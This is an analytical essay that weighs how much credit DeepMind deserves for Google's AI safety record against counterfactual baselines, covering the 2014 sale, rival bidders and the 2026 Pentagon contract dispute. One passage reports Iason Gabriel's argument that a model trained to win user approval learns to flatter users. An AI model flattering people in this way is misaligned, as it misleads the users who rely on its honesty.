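# Google without DeepMind as the baseline for judging DeepMind's safety record

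## DeepMind, Google and the meaning of a baseline

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014, on conditions that included an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use of its technology. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, which Google had started in-house in 2011 to work on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). The merged unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. Here, "DeepMind" alone means the London lab before the merger.

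In the years after it bought DeepMind, Google published research on AI safety, withheld finished chatbots from the public and made a pledge about weapons. How much of this was due to DeepMind depends on what Google would have done without it.

### The lab and its buyer

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before he began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand. Suleyman was a friend from his youth. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, gives 15 November 2010 as the official founding date. DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis had already announced this aim in August at the Singularity Summit, a conference of futurists on San Francisco Bay. He wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI),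 a hypothetical program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a human.

At least one founder thought from early on that such a program could be very dangerous. In 2011, a year after DeepMind was formed, Legg gave an interview about the risks, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI, he said it might be 5% or 50% and that he thought nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that anyone could make AGI safe before researchers understood how it would work. Peter Thiel, the investor who put in £1.4m of the lab's first £2m, had the opposite worry. Hodson recalls him telling the Singularity Summit in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the new age would take too long to arrive.

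Google already had its own AI programme before it bought DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng started Google Brain in 2011. A year later the group trained a large network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and the network learned to recognise cats without labelled examples. In 2013 Google hired Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and bought his small company. It then bought DeepMind, for a price that press reports put between $400m and $650m.

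For nine years Google (and from 2015 its parent company, Alphabet) kept two AI groups, DeepMind and Brain. On the day they merged, Hassabis wrote in a note to staff that the combined unit would reach its goals faster, and do so "safely and responsibly" (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. The leadership changed again on 5 August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis was giving up daily management of the unit and that Dean was leaving Google.

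| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | Hassabis presents his plan for AGI at the Singularity Summit |
| 15 November 2010 | Official founding of DeepMind |
| 2011 | Google Brain starts work |
| 2013 | Google hires Hinton; DeepMind negotiates its sale and publishes a program that learns to play Atari games |
| 26 January 2014 | Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Founding of OpenAI, a rival lab in San Francisco |
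| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the Transformer, the design behind today's language models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 20 April 2023 | DeepMind and Google Brain merge into Google DeepMind |
| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis becomes chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet; Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over daily operations |

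### Credit as a difference

Judging DeepMind's record requires an estimate of what Google would have done without it, as well as a list of DeepMind's good deeds. In 2016, for example, DeepMind announced that its algorithms had cut the energy used for cooling Google's data centres by 40%. Insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, and Google had been using algorithms to optimise its data centres since long before DeepMind existed. The saving may well have been real, but Google's engineers would presumably have kept improving their own methods, so DeepMind can take credit only for the part of the 40% that they would have missed.

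The *counterfactual baseline* is the course of events that would probably have followed without the thing under judgement. *Counterfactual credit* is the value of what happened minus the value of that baseline:

credit = V(what happened) − V(baseline)

An invented case shows how much credit measured against a baseline can differ from an ordinary record of achievement. A company called Crane owns a lab called Harbour. Over five years, Harbour publishes thirty good papers on AI safety and persuades Crane to keep a faulty chatbot off the market for a year. A panel of experts gives this record 10 points, the best score in the industry. However, Crane had set aside money for a safety team before it heard of Harbour, and that team would have written thirty papers just as good. Crane's lawyers, who worried about the company's reputation, would have held the chatbot back for the same year. The baseline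 therefore also scores 10 points, and Harbour's credit is 10 − 10 = 0.

A smaller lab called Mill publishes six papers and withholds none, which earns it 3 points. Its owner has no interest in safety and would have scored 0 without it, so Mill's credit is 3. Mill has made more difference than Harbour despite a much poorer record. Credit can also be negative. If Crane cancelled its own team because it had Harbour, and that team would have earned 12 points, then Harbour's credit is −2, even though its papers are all sound.

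Often a company would probably have done the same thing later. If Crane would have hired its safety team in 2018 and Harbour's arrival brought the date forward to 2016, Harbour earns credit only for the two extra years of the team's work and for whatever followed from the early start.

The subtraction gives an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough. Harbour's scientists and Crane's lawyers both wanted to stop the chatbot, and either group could have done it alone. With either group removed, the chatbot still stays in the laboratory, so each group gets zero credit, while the two together get credit for the full year. A group can therefore work hard for an outcome and still get zero credit, so the score doesn't measure anyone's character. Legg's alarm in 2011 was sincere as far as anyone can tell, and it predates Google's money. It is evidence about what DeepMind would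 try to do, which is a separate question from whether Google ended up behaving differently.

Nobody can observe how Google would have behaved without DeepMind, so the evidence has to be indirect: how Google behaved before 2014, how Google Brain behaved afterwards, and how the companies that might have bought DeepMind turned out. Testimony helps, but the people who know most also have the most at stake. Much of the inside story of DeepMind comes from *The Infinity Machine*, a book that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby published in March 2026. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby also spoke to rivals, business partners and an estranged co-founder. Even so, the book's main source on what DeepMind prevented or made possible is often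 Hassabis, whose own credit is in question. Hodson's article has the opposite weakness, because Hassabis declined to speak to him and most of his 25 sources were anonymous.

### Three things "Google without DeepMind" can mean

**DeepMind stays independent.** In this scenario, the lab does its work outside Google. Hodson's and Mallaby's accounts disagree about how realistic this was. Hodson writes that Hassabis had no need to sell, since there was plenty of cash and he had a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby writes that money was getting tight, that Thiel had declined to invest further by late 2012, and that Hassabis disliked the time he was losing to fundraising.

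Later figures support Mallaby, at least for a lab of the size DeepMind became. In 2017 it spent £200m on staff alone and lost £282m. Hassabis had also closed his previous games company, Elixir, in 2005 after several flops. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright, but most of that money came after investors saw what language models could do. An independent DeepMind would probably have been smaller and slower, with more say over its own technology. Google would have kept reading its papers and competing with it for staff, so DeepMind would still have had some influence on Google.

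**DeepMind goes to another buyer.** Facebook and Elon Musk both wanted the lab. In this version, its researchers work for a competitor, and Google's managers have a reason to hurry that they did not have in 2014. Hodson argues that in the years after the sale, Google was better off with DeepMind's people working for it than for Facebook or Apple. This comparison measures Google's ownership against another buyer's, so the result depends heavily on who that buyer is and what terms they would have accepted.

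**DeepMind never exists.** In this version, history changes in 2010. Google still has Google Brain and Hinton, but not the Atari program, AlphaGo, or a group of executives in London who talk about AGI as a danger. Some of the people DeepMind hired would have joined Google anyway, though perhaps fewer than one might think, because many of its early recruits came from Europe, where, in Hodson's account, the Silicon Valley giants were not looking. This version is closest to the plain meaning of "what did DeepMind change at Google?" It is also the hardest to estimate, because it requires rewriting more than a decade of the field's history instead of a single transaction.

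The versions in which DeepMind stays independent or goes to another buyer can be weighted by probability and averaged, because both could have followed from a failed sale to Google. A world in which the lab never existed could not have, so it needs a separate calculation. Someone asking whether Hassabis was right to sell to Google should use the failed sale as the baseline, while someone asking whether DeepMind made Google more careful should mostly use the world without the lab.

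### Effects on Google and effects on the world

A change at Google may make no difference to the world as a whole. If ten safety researchers leave university posts to join DeepMind and continue the same work, Google gains ten safety researchers, but the total number in the world stays the same. Conversely, the sale of DeepMind to Google may have had its largest consequences outside the company if, as some people argue, it provoked the founding of OpenAI.

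The example of Crane and Harbour shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In the new figures below, Crane is less diligent than before and would not have matched Harbour's work by itself. Crane scores 10 with Harbour inside it, and all other companies and labs together score 20. The remaining rows are guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

| | Crane | Everyone else | World total | Credit, counting Crane only | Credit, counting the world |
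|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 | 20 | 30 | | |
| Harbour stays independent | 7 | 26 | 33 | +3 | −3 |
| Harbour goes to another buyer | 4 | 24 | 28 | +6 | +2 |
| Harbour never exists | 6 | 21 | 27 | +4 | +3 |

If Harbour stays independent, Crane copies some of its habits and reaches 7, while Harbour does more for safety than it did under Crane. In that case, the purchase improved Crane's conduct but made the world worse off. If a rival buys Harbour, Crane cuts corners to keep up and drops to 4, so the purchase looks best in this case if we judge it only by Crane's conduct. If Harbour never exists, its scientists scatter, and a little of their work gets done elsewhere. The credit ranges from −3 to +6 across these cases, even though the record in the top row is the same in all of them.

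Suppose that, had the sale failed, Harbour would have had a 25% chance of staying independent and a 75% chance of being bought by a rival. Without the purchase, Crane's expected score is then 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.75, and the world's is 0.25 × 33 + 0.75 × 28 = 29.25. Against this baseline, the purchase raises Crane's score by 5.25 points but the world's by only 0.75, so most of the apparent improvement was a transfer from one company to another.

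Real events have no ready-made scores, and people disagree about whether some of them were good or bad. About 280m people watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and Hodson notes that the victory came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. It greatly increased the world's interest in AI, but may have done little to make Google's managers more cautious. Thiel, who feared that progress would be too slow, would have counted the early win as a gain. Legg's 2011 interview suggests how the match might have done harm. He thought awareness of AI risk was too low, but also feared that once the mainstream began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

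## Three answers to what DeepMind changed

Hassabis believes that he and his colleagues made Google safer from the inside. Sceptics reply that Google's business and its own staff would have led it to behave much the same without them, and some critics argue that selling DeepMind to Google did harm. DeepMind's counterfactual credit is positive on the first view, near zero on the second and negative on the third.

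### DeepMind made Google safer

Hassabis is the main advocate of this view. His argument grew out of his attempt to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected. Hassabis tells Mallaby what he concluded in a passage of *The Infinity Machine*, which *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length.

The founders had wanted "trustless" guarantees, which would work no matter who was in charge at Google. Hassabis came to doubt that this was realistic. He says a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". A safety charter has a different weakness, because the people drafting it must set limits years in advance and will probably set them in the wrong places. If a 2014 charter had banned programs that write other programs, the ban might have looked sensible at the time. But it would have outlawed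 today's coding assistants without preventing a chatbot from flattering a lonely teenager.

So Hassabis decided to work more closely with Google instead of seeking distance from it, and to put the effort that had gone into negotiating into earning trust. He saw two benefits. Someone who takes part in decisions can help decide safety issues when they come up. He also gets to know the people at Google and shares successes with them, which presumably gives them a reason to listen when he objects. He describes the change as growing up, from idealist to realist, "but hopefully still with your values".

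Mallaby calls this perhaps the best comfort available, which is modest praise from a biographer with so much access to his subject. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a review of the book, complains that Mallaby lets no doubt about Hassabis's sincerity spoil the hero's story. The reviewer is hardly neutral and thinks few serious people expect AGI soon, but notes Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. That matters because outsiders cannot check a person's candour as they can a contract.

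Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, holds a position close to Hassabis's. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that deciding what safety work to do is a smaller problem than carrying it out within the competing constraints of a frontier company. He wants safety advocates to spend their time on expert oversight, governance and practical research instead of seeking commitments from companies. If he is right, a few well-placed insiders may do more for safety than a signed commitment.

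The career of Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, suggests how such influence might work. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese profile, the founders wanted philosophers involved early because they expected AGI and didn't want to wait until the technology was mature to consider its ethics. In 2021 Gabriel's team warned that language models could spread bias and false information and could lead users to trust them as if they were people. He later argued that a model trained to win users' approval will learn to flatter them, because that is the most efficient way to get it. Huxiu reports that this work has influenced how Google trains Gemini. This links DeepMind's early hiring to a Google product, though Google also employed its own ethics researchers who were worried about language models.

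Hassabis compares two strategies for a lab that Google already owns and concludes that trust works better than formal structures. He could be right even if DeepMind had no effect on Google. To show that DeepMind made Google safer, he would need to identify decisions that went differently because he was involved, and he offers none in the passage that Turner quotes.

Trust of this kind also belongs to a person and doesn't pass automatically to a successor. Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations from Hassabis in August 2026, reports directly to Pichai, as Nolan notes. Hassabis still has a seat, but he is further from the daily decisions about models. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he also wants a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier labs, modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. This is compatible with his doubts about company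 boards, and it suggests that he no longer expects trust inside one company to be enough, if he ever did.

### Google would have behaved much the same

No well-known figure seems to have argued for this answer at length, but there is a serious case for it. Google depends on its search engine, so it had good reason to keep a program that invents facts away from the public, as its executives' remarks on chatbots suggest. It would have had the same reason if DeepMind had never existed.

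Google also had its own reservations about military AI. In an April 2025 interview that Turner quotes, Hinton said he knew that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin disliked military uses of AI. Turner attributes Google's 2018 AI principles, which ruled out work on weapons, to pressure from employees. If Turner is right, much of the restraint that outsiders associate with DeepMind came from the staff of a company already wary of military AI.

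The 2026 dispute over the Pentagon also fits this picture. Anthropic, a rival lab, had refused to let the American military use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and sued when the government retaliated. Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was lobbying against a similar deal. He writes that none of the other prominent people he approached took any visible action to stop it. Hassabis passed Turner's proposal for safeguards to policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. So the most public resistance from the top of the company came from Dean, whom Google had hired 15 years before it bought DeepMind. But Dean had worked alongside DeepMind for years, which may have influenced his views.

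Incentives would also explain when Google changed. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". According to Huxiu, Hassabis admits that the fierce commercial competition departs from his original plan, in which people would have weighed each step more carefully. His convictions don't seem to have changed much between 2021 and 2023, but by 2023 Google had more to lose by waiting. This shows that competitive pressure could outweigh his convictions, but not whether he made a difference in the years when Google had little to lose by waiting.

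A reader who had worked at Google from 2013 to 2017 commented on *Why I left Google DeepMind* on the forum LessWrong, calling the outcome "structurally very predictable" and Google a "moral maze", a term for a large organisation whose managers get ahead by pleasing those above them, whatever their private ethics. A single anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Dean made a related point when he left to start a company. In an interview that Nolan cites, he said that working outside a public company gives his team the freedom to make decisions that may not serve its purest financial interests. Dean seems to have found that freedom limited at Google, even though he had been one of its most powerful engineers for most of its history.

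### The sale made matters worse

DeepMind had no products when Google bought it, and The Critic's reviewer concludes that Google was really buying Hassabis. A group of researchers came with him who later won Google enormous prestige and, after 2023, led its effort to catch up with OpenAI. Anyone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous in the hands of a large company has to count this against the sale, even if the researchers had good intentions.

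The sale may also have created a competitor. In Mallaby's account, Musk was bitter that DeepMind had rejected his bid, and he attended a meeting of its safety board before helping to found OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project, and OpenAI's founding ended that hope.

A broader version of this complaint takes a world without DeepMind as the baseline, so it hardly matters who bought the lab. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that people worried about AI risk played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The speaker would "feel better about a world where none of these would exist" and suspects that these people made AI arrive sooner.

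Most critics, though, start from the promises. Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that the military would not use its technology, but in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls this "a cautionary tale". The title of Andreas Kirsch's June 2026 essay, *Trust is not Governance*, sums up the objection to Hassabis's approach. A company's staff and the public may trust an executive to behave well, but governance gives somebody else the power to check what he does and stop him.

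Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, has given the most detailed answer to Hassabis's argument. He accepts that a board might fail at a critical moment, but replies that a person involved in the company's decisions faces the same moment with no transparency and worse incentives, since they have shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a self-image that depends on the job. He also points out that Hassabis first tried to get a formal structure, and decided that trust was better only after Pichai had turned him down. This gives some reason to suspect a rationalisation, although people do sometimes learn from a failed negotiation.

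They disagree just as sharply about fixed rules. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of Google's new AI principles, which no longer contained the bans on weapons and surveillance. He later told an interviewer that nothing had changed, because the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner doesn't consider that a principle, because he thinks a principle is something a person commits to in advance so that he can't talk himself out of it later. Hassabis is right that old limits can turn out to be misplaced, and the charter that bans coding assistants would have been a nuisance. However, outsiders can hold someone to very little if his rule lets him weigh everything again each time.

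Turner challenges Hassabis to show what his seat at the table has produced. He writes that the Pentagon contract contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns and that its terms were weaker than OpenAI's, though he allows that Hassabis's presence may have "averted something worse". By itself, this evidence supports the view that DeepMind made no difference at least as well as the view that it did harm, because failing to improve the contract would have the same effect as not being there.

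To give DeepMind negative credit, critics need to show some further damage, and Turner describes one kind. He argues that when people sign a pledge against autonomous weapons and then stay while their company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons, everyone who deals with them learns to discount their next promise. There may be a second kind. Some researchers probably joined DeepMind, and some outsiders probably worried less about Google, because of conditions that did not last. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

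The critics don't agree on a remedy. Kirsch backs the staff's request for union recognition. Fortune (2026) reported in May that in a ballot of Communication Workers Union members at Google DeepMind, 98% of voters supported the campaign to end American and Israeli military use of Google's AI. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 London employees will soon vote on union representation, and that the organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. Others have left. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over existing military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse.

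Turner had judged that petitions, strikes and even mass resignations would fail, and that Google would listen only to a few people it could hardly replace. He designed a review body of seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise on military contracts. Management could overrule it, but the decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI employees. The structure was designed to need very little trust, but it still depended on the chief scientist staying reasonable for long enough to fill the seats. Dean, who then held that post, didn't take up the idea, and five months later he left Google. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

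### The argument that nobody can know the baseline

All of these views require a guess about events that never happened, and one might reasonably refuse to make it. People rarely develop that refusal into a full argument about DeepMind. The speaker on the Effective Altruism Forum comes close, wishing for a world without the three labs but admitting to being "quite uncertain".

Two points strengthen this argument. First, small personal events may have had large effects. Mallaby suggests that Musk's boasting about his stake in DeepMind helped to interest Larry Page, Google's other founder, in buying it, and nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if Musk had kept quiet. Second, the kind of influence Hassabis describes leaves few traces. If his colleagues drop a reckless plan because they expect him to object, there is no vote or memo, and he may never hear of it himself.

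Turner's answer is that real influence ought to show somewhere. Sympathetic explanations of what powerful people do in private "predict visible impact", he writes, and he sees almost none. His reasoning is sound in principle, but how far it goes depends on the numbers. Suppose that an influential Hassabis would have had a 60% chance of getting at least one binding safeguard into the Pentagon contract, and that Google would have had a 20% chance of getting one without his influence. The contract has no such safeguard. That outcome had a probability of 40% if he was influential and 80% if he was not, so someone who started out undecided should now believe in his influence with probability

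0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3

That is a real shift, but far from proof. If the Pentagon would have rejected binding terms from anyone, both chances of success fall to nearly zero and the contract is almost no evidence about Hassabis. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused his safeguards, but his point that OpenAI got better terms suggests that there was at least some room to bargain.

So the sceptics are probably right that nobody will ever reliably measure how much credit DeepMind deserves. Some guesses are still better than others, because the baseline can be split into smaller questions, and there is evidence on several of them.

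### The cruxes

The three answers conflict less than they seem to, because DeepMind's effect on Google can differ from its effect on the world. A finding on any question below can favour one answer without necessarily refuting the others.

| Question | Favours "DeepMind made Google safer" | Favours "Google would have behaved much the same" | Favours "the sale made matters worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
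| Where would DeepMind have gone? | To a less careful buyer, with Google racing to keep up | Google's conduct would not have depended on the answer | It could have stayed independent, or found a buyer that accepted firmer limits |
| What would Google have built alone? | Equally powerful systems, with fewer worried people in charge | Similar systems with similar safeguards | Weaker systems, or the same ones years later |
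| Did the conditions of sale bind anyone? | Google gave up something it wanted because of them | Google kept them only while it had no wish to break them | People relied on them, and they gave way once they became costly |
| Would OpenAI have existed anyway? | Yes, so the sale bears no blame for the race | Yes, and competition would have changed Google in the same way | No, its founders acted because Google owned DeepMind |
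| Was the safety research replaceable? | No, it needed DeepMind's people and Google's money | Yes, Google Brain would soon have done similar work | Yes, and the same people would have worked more freely elsewhere |
| Why did Google hold back its chatbots? | DeepMind's leaders objected on grounds of safety and won | Executives feared for search and the company's reputation | DeepMind's caution left the first big release to a less careful rival |
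| Who shaped military policy? | DeepMind's founders, through the sale and later in private | Google's employees, founders and commercial interests | DeepMind's leaders, by lending their names to weaker rules |

Many of DeepMind's admirers credit the lab both with making Google a leader in AI and with making it careful, but the first claim weakens the second. If Google would have been much weaker in AI without DeepMind, then Hassabis brought with him part of the danger he helped to manage. The case for his safety record is strongest if Google Brain would have produced equally powerful models on its own, but that would also make DeepMind's scientific contribution to Google look smaller.

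## Who else might have owned DeepMind

Google had at least two rivals for DeepMind in 2013, Facebook and Elon Musk, and Hassabis could also have turned everyone down. The effect of Google's purchase depends partly on how close each alternative came to happening.

### The contest of 2013

DeepMind began the year without further backing from Thiel, who had declined to invest more because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book. It had still raised more than $50m and had at least 50 staff, according to a Re/code source quoted in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*. That money could have paid a team of 50 for several years, which may be why Hodson wrote that there was plenty of cash. But Hassabis wanted a far larger lab, and at its 2017 staff costs DeepMind would have spent $50m in about two months.

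Musk unintentionally helped to find the buyer. Hassabis had convinced him that AI might be dangerous, and he put $5m into DeepMind to monitor it. A few weeks after talking to Hassabis, he described the company to Larry Page, according to Time's *The Control Key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Page approached Hassabis in June 2013, according to Mallaby. Google Brain was already adding neural networks to Google's search and advertising, so Page didn't need products from DeepMind and could let the lab stay in London and continue its research.

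Facebook was in serious talks with DeepMind by late 2013. Mallaby writes that it offered a lower price per share than Google, with large signing bonuses, and that its head of corporate development dismissed talk of governance. Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, but decided against selling to him because Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

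The bonuses help explain why accounts differ on which company bid more. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* cites reports of a Facebook offer as high as $800m, and the journalist Cade Metz writes that the founders would have made about twice as much from Facebook as from Google. Suppose, with invented figures, that Facebook offered $400m for the shares and $400m in bonuses, while Google offered $650m for the shares alone. An investor with a fifth of the shares would get $80m from Facebook and $130m from Google. A founder with a tenth of the shares and a $90m bonus would get $130m from Facebook and $65m from Google. On terms like these, investors would make more from Google and founders would make more from Facebook. If Metz is right, the founders gave up a lot of money, which is some evidence that they cared about the other terms.

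Musk was dismayed to hear of Google's plans to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013. He and Page had already quarrelled about whether it would matter if machines surpassed humans. Time reports that Page thought Musk's concern for human consciousness was sentimental nonsense and accused him of being a "specist". According to Business Insider, Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", and he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money for a bid. Mallaby writes that Musk also proposed that Tesla or SpaceX absorb the lab. The bid with Nosek never reached DeepMind's board.

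Meanwhile, Google's head of engineering, Alan Eustace, had flown to London in December with Geoffrey Hinton to inspect DeepMind's work. Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but not the price, and AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave only a range from press reports. Re/code first reported $400m, and Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014) quoted its story the same day. The Information, another news site, reported more than $500m. My Startup World's *Google Acquires UK Artificial Intelligence Startup* put the price at about £300m ($500m), Hodson later wrote $600m, and Mallaby gives $650m. The figures may differ partly because some reporters counted payments that depended on staff staying at the company and others did not. The highest figure, $650m, was about four days of Google's 2013 revenue.

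Accounts conflict more seriously on why the Facebook talks ended. The Information wrote at the time that the reason was unclear, and other reports said Facebook broke off the negotiations. Mallaby writes that Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg. Elsewhere, Zuckerberg is reported to have been flexible about many things but unwilling to let Hassabis keep control of the lab. A source in My Startup World's article said that Google had moved "extremely quickly" to beat Facebook, which is hard to reconcile with an approach in June, though the last stage may have been fast. Facebook may no longer have been an option by January 2014 if it ended the talks, but Hassabis could probably have gone back if he was the one who ended them.

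Most of these details come from the people who sold DeepMind or from a bidder who lost, and far fewer come from the buyers' side. Hassabis has an incentive to remember choosing a buyer for its understanding of AI, and Mallaby relies heavily on him. Musk is presumably the source for much of Isaacson's version, which Time and Business Insider both repeat, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

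### If Google's bid had failed

As a rough guess, if Page had lost interest in the autumn of 2013, there is a 40% chance that Facebook would have bought DeepMind, a 35% chance that the lab would have stayed independent for at least several years, a 15% chance that rivals would have hired away its best people until little remained, and a 10% chance that Musk would have bought it. The order of these outcomes is easier to defend than the numbers. If Google had dropped out because Page refused the founders' conditions, they might have given up on large companies altogether, which would make independence the most likely outcome.

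### Facebook

Facebook had the money and was already negotiating. Thiel, DeepMind's first big investor, also sat on Facebook's board. Hassabis disliked what he heard at dinner, and because Google was also bidding, he could turn Facebook down and still sell, though for less money. Without Google, refusing Facebook would have meant going back to fundraising, which he hated.

His reading of Zuckerberg looks fair in hindsight. Two months after Google bought DeepMind, Facebook agreed to buy Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, for about $2bn, roughly three times the highest reported price for DeepMind. In December 2013 it had hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks at New York University, to run a new AI laboratory. LeCun has long dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world. Legg would have had to make the case for safety research to LeCun or Zuckerberg, without a safety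 board to appeal to. Facebook let its researchers publish freely, so some of the work would probably have appeared anyway, but later and from a smaller team.

Google would have lost the most in this case. Facebook, its main competitor in online advertising, would have had both LeCun's group and DeepMind, and Google would have found it harder to hire from either.

### Musk

On paper, Musk could have afforded DeepMind. Tesla was worth about $20bn, so paying $650m in new shares would have diluted existing shareholders by about 3%. But the lab also needed money every year after the purchase, and computers on a scale that only a few companies had. *Book review* suggests that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and that Musk's ability to raise the money looked doubtful without Thiel. Mallaby says little about why Hassabis refused Musk, and other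 sources disagree about whether Musk or Google offered more autonomy.

Of the three would-be owners, Musk worried most about AI. He was still worried in February 2016, when he wrote in an email that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind increases every year". OpenAI later published the email during its dispute with him. Page, who led Google's purchase himself according to Re/code's sources, had been dismissive of the danger. If the owner's concern about AI were all that mattered, Musk would therefore have been the best choice.

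Musk's plans for the lab were less reassuring. He wanted it to work on self-driving cars for Tesla, which would have left less time for other research. SpaceX had already won launch contracts from the US Air Force, so a ban on military use would have been awkward there. He has since merged his own AI company into a conglomerate worth more than a trillion dollars, and the reviewer wonders whether his fear of corporate control was partly a fear of Google. Under Musk, DeepMind's safety policy would have depended on his opinions, and nobody would have been in a position to overrule him. Google would have lost the same researchers as in a sale to Facebook, but to a company that competed with it mainly in self-driving cars.

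### Independence

The founders could have written their own rules only if DeepMind had stayed independent, so the case against the sale depends most on whether that was realistic. The LessWrong reviewer takes the later fundraising of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that it was "possible, but hard". OpenAI began less than two years after the sale, so a few rich people were clearly willing to pay for this kind of research by then. Hassabis and Suleyman later persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1bn towards taking DeepMind back out of Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*.

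This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of OpenAI's first money came from people alarmed that Google owned DeepMind, especially Musk, and they might have given less if DeepMind had stayed independent. When Hoffman made his pledge to DeepMind, it had already benefited from Google's money and computers. OpenAI and Anthropic are also examples of labs that succeeded, and not every well-funded lab did. Suleyman's later company, Inflection, raised more than $1bn, but he and most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024.

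The successful labs also relied on large companies. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that AGI would need less than $10bn of hardware, according to emails OpenAI published. He meant this to be encouraging, but $10bn was about 15 times the highest reported price for DeepMind. Two years later OpenAI took $1bn from Microsoft, and Anthropic has since taken money from Amazon and Google. If it had stayed independent, DeepMind would probably have needed a similar deal by the end of the decade, quite possibly with Google.

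An independent DeepMind could have banned military customers and given a safety board real power, with no parent company to object. It would also have needed income much sooner. Axios reports that OpenAI was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14bn for 2026, while Hassabis said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". A lab funded by game sales, as he had planned, would have had little to spare for studying risks that might be decades away. Google's money gave DeepMind time, but it also funded the rapid growth in AI research that made the risks more pressing.

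Google would have lost less if DeepMind had stayed independent than if a rival had bought it. Google might have bought a minority stake or sold DeepMind computing time. But it could not have counted on merging the lab with Google Brain in 2023, or on Hassabis leading work on Gemini. Axios credits Gemini with forcing OpenAI into a "code red" at the end of 2025.

### A scattered team

DeepMind's value lay almost entirely in its people, and Re/code's sources described Google's purchase as largely a way of acquiring talent. Facebook bid for the whole company and also tried to hire Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher who had done his doctorate under LeCun. The attempt failed, and he later became Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. If he had accepted, colleagues might well have followed. Facebook was prepared to pay DeepMind's staff large signing bonuses as part of a purchase,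 so it could have offered the same bonuses to hire them away without buying the company.

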